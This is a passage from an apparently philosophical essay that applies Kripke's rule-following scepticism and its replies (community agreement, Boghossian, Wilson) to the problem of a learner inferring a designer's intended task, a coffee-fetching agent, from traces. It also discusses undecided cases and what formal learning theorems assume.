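For a real task with a limit of, say, 20 events, the designer could judge any single trace, so the first objection largely disappears, but the other two remain.

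### What other people would accept

Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about the designer determines which task she means, and asks instead when people may say that someone means something. They may say that she means the coffee task if her verdicts agree with theirs in enough cases. This explains how colleagues can correct her when she overlooks a late coffee visit, which her own dispositions could not explain.

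But a community also has a limited history and may never have considered the trace in question. Its members could all make the same mistake. Boghossian and others raise the deeper objection that "agree with the others" is itself a rule. If no fact determines how to continue "plus", it is unclear what determines how to continue "agree".

George Wilson reads the sceptical argument as refuting the view that standards of meaning are fixed in advance. He thinks there can still be another kind of fact about meaning, because on his account what people mean is settled only over time. Critics reply that this account also faces the original problem.

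### Cases that nobody considered

These answers have different consequences for a designer who left a case open. If she never thought about a coffee visit at event 101 but would accept it without hesitation, the dispositional answer implies that her task covered it. Suppose instead that the coffee machine is broken and the agent brings tea. She may hesitate, or answer differently depending on the wording of the question. If so, she has no stable disposition, and there may be no correct verdict for a learner to discover. Her reply would be a new decision about the task.

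A learner can represent such a gap with a third verdict, "undecided", beside success and failure. Several automata may then classify the undecided traces differently without any being wrong. In an ordinary version space, by contrast, one automaton is correct and the learner does not yet know which. If the designer's first answer is recorded as an ordinary label, the learner can no longer tell from the sample whether she reported an existing intention or formed a new one.

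### What the theorems take for granted

The formal results answer part of Goodman's question. For a fixed set of events and candidate tasks, they show which traces separate the candidates, how many traces are enough, and which learners avoid unnecessary changes. They do not justify the limit on the number of states or the choice of events, and the switch task shows that the choice of events can decide the outcome.

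Kripke's question arises before inference begins, because identification in the limit, PAC learning and characteristic samples all assume a target that already classifies every trace. Even if a sample leaves only one three-state machine, the sceptic can still ask what makes it a fact that the designer's rule had three states, or that she meant the same thing by "coffee" throughout.
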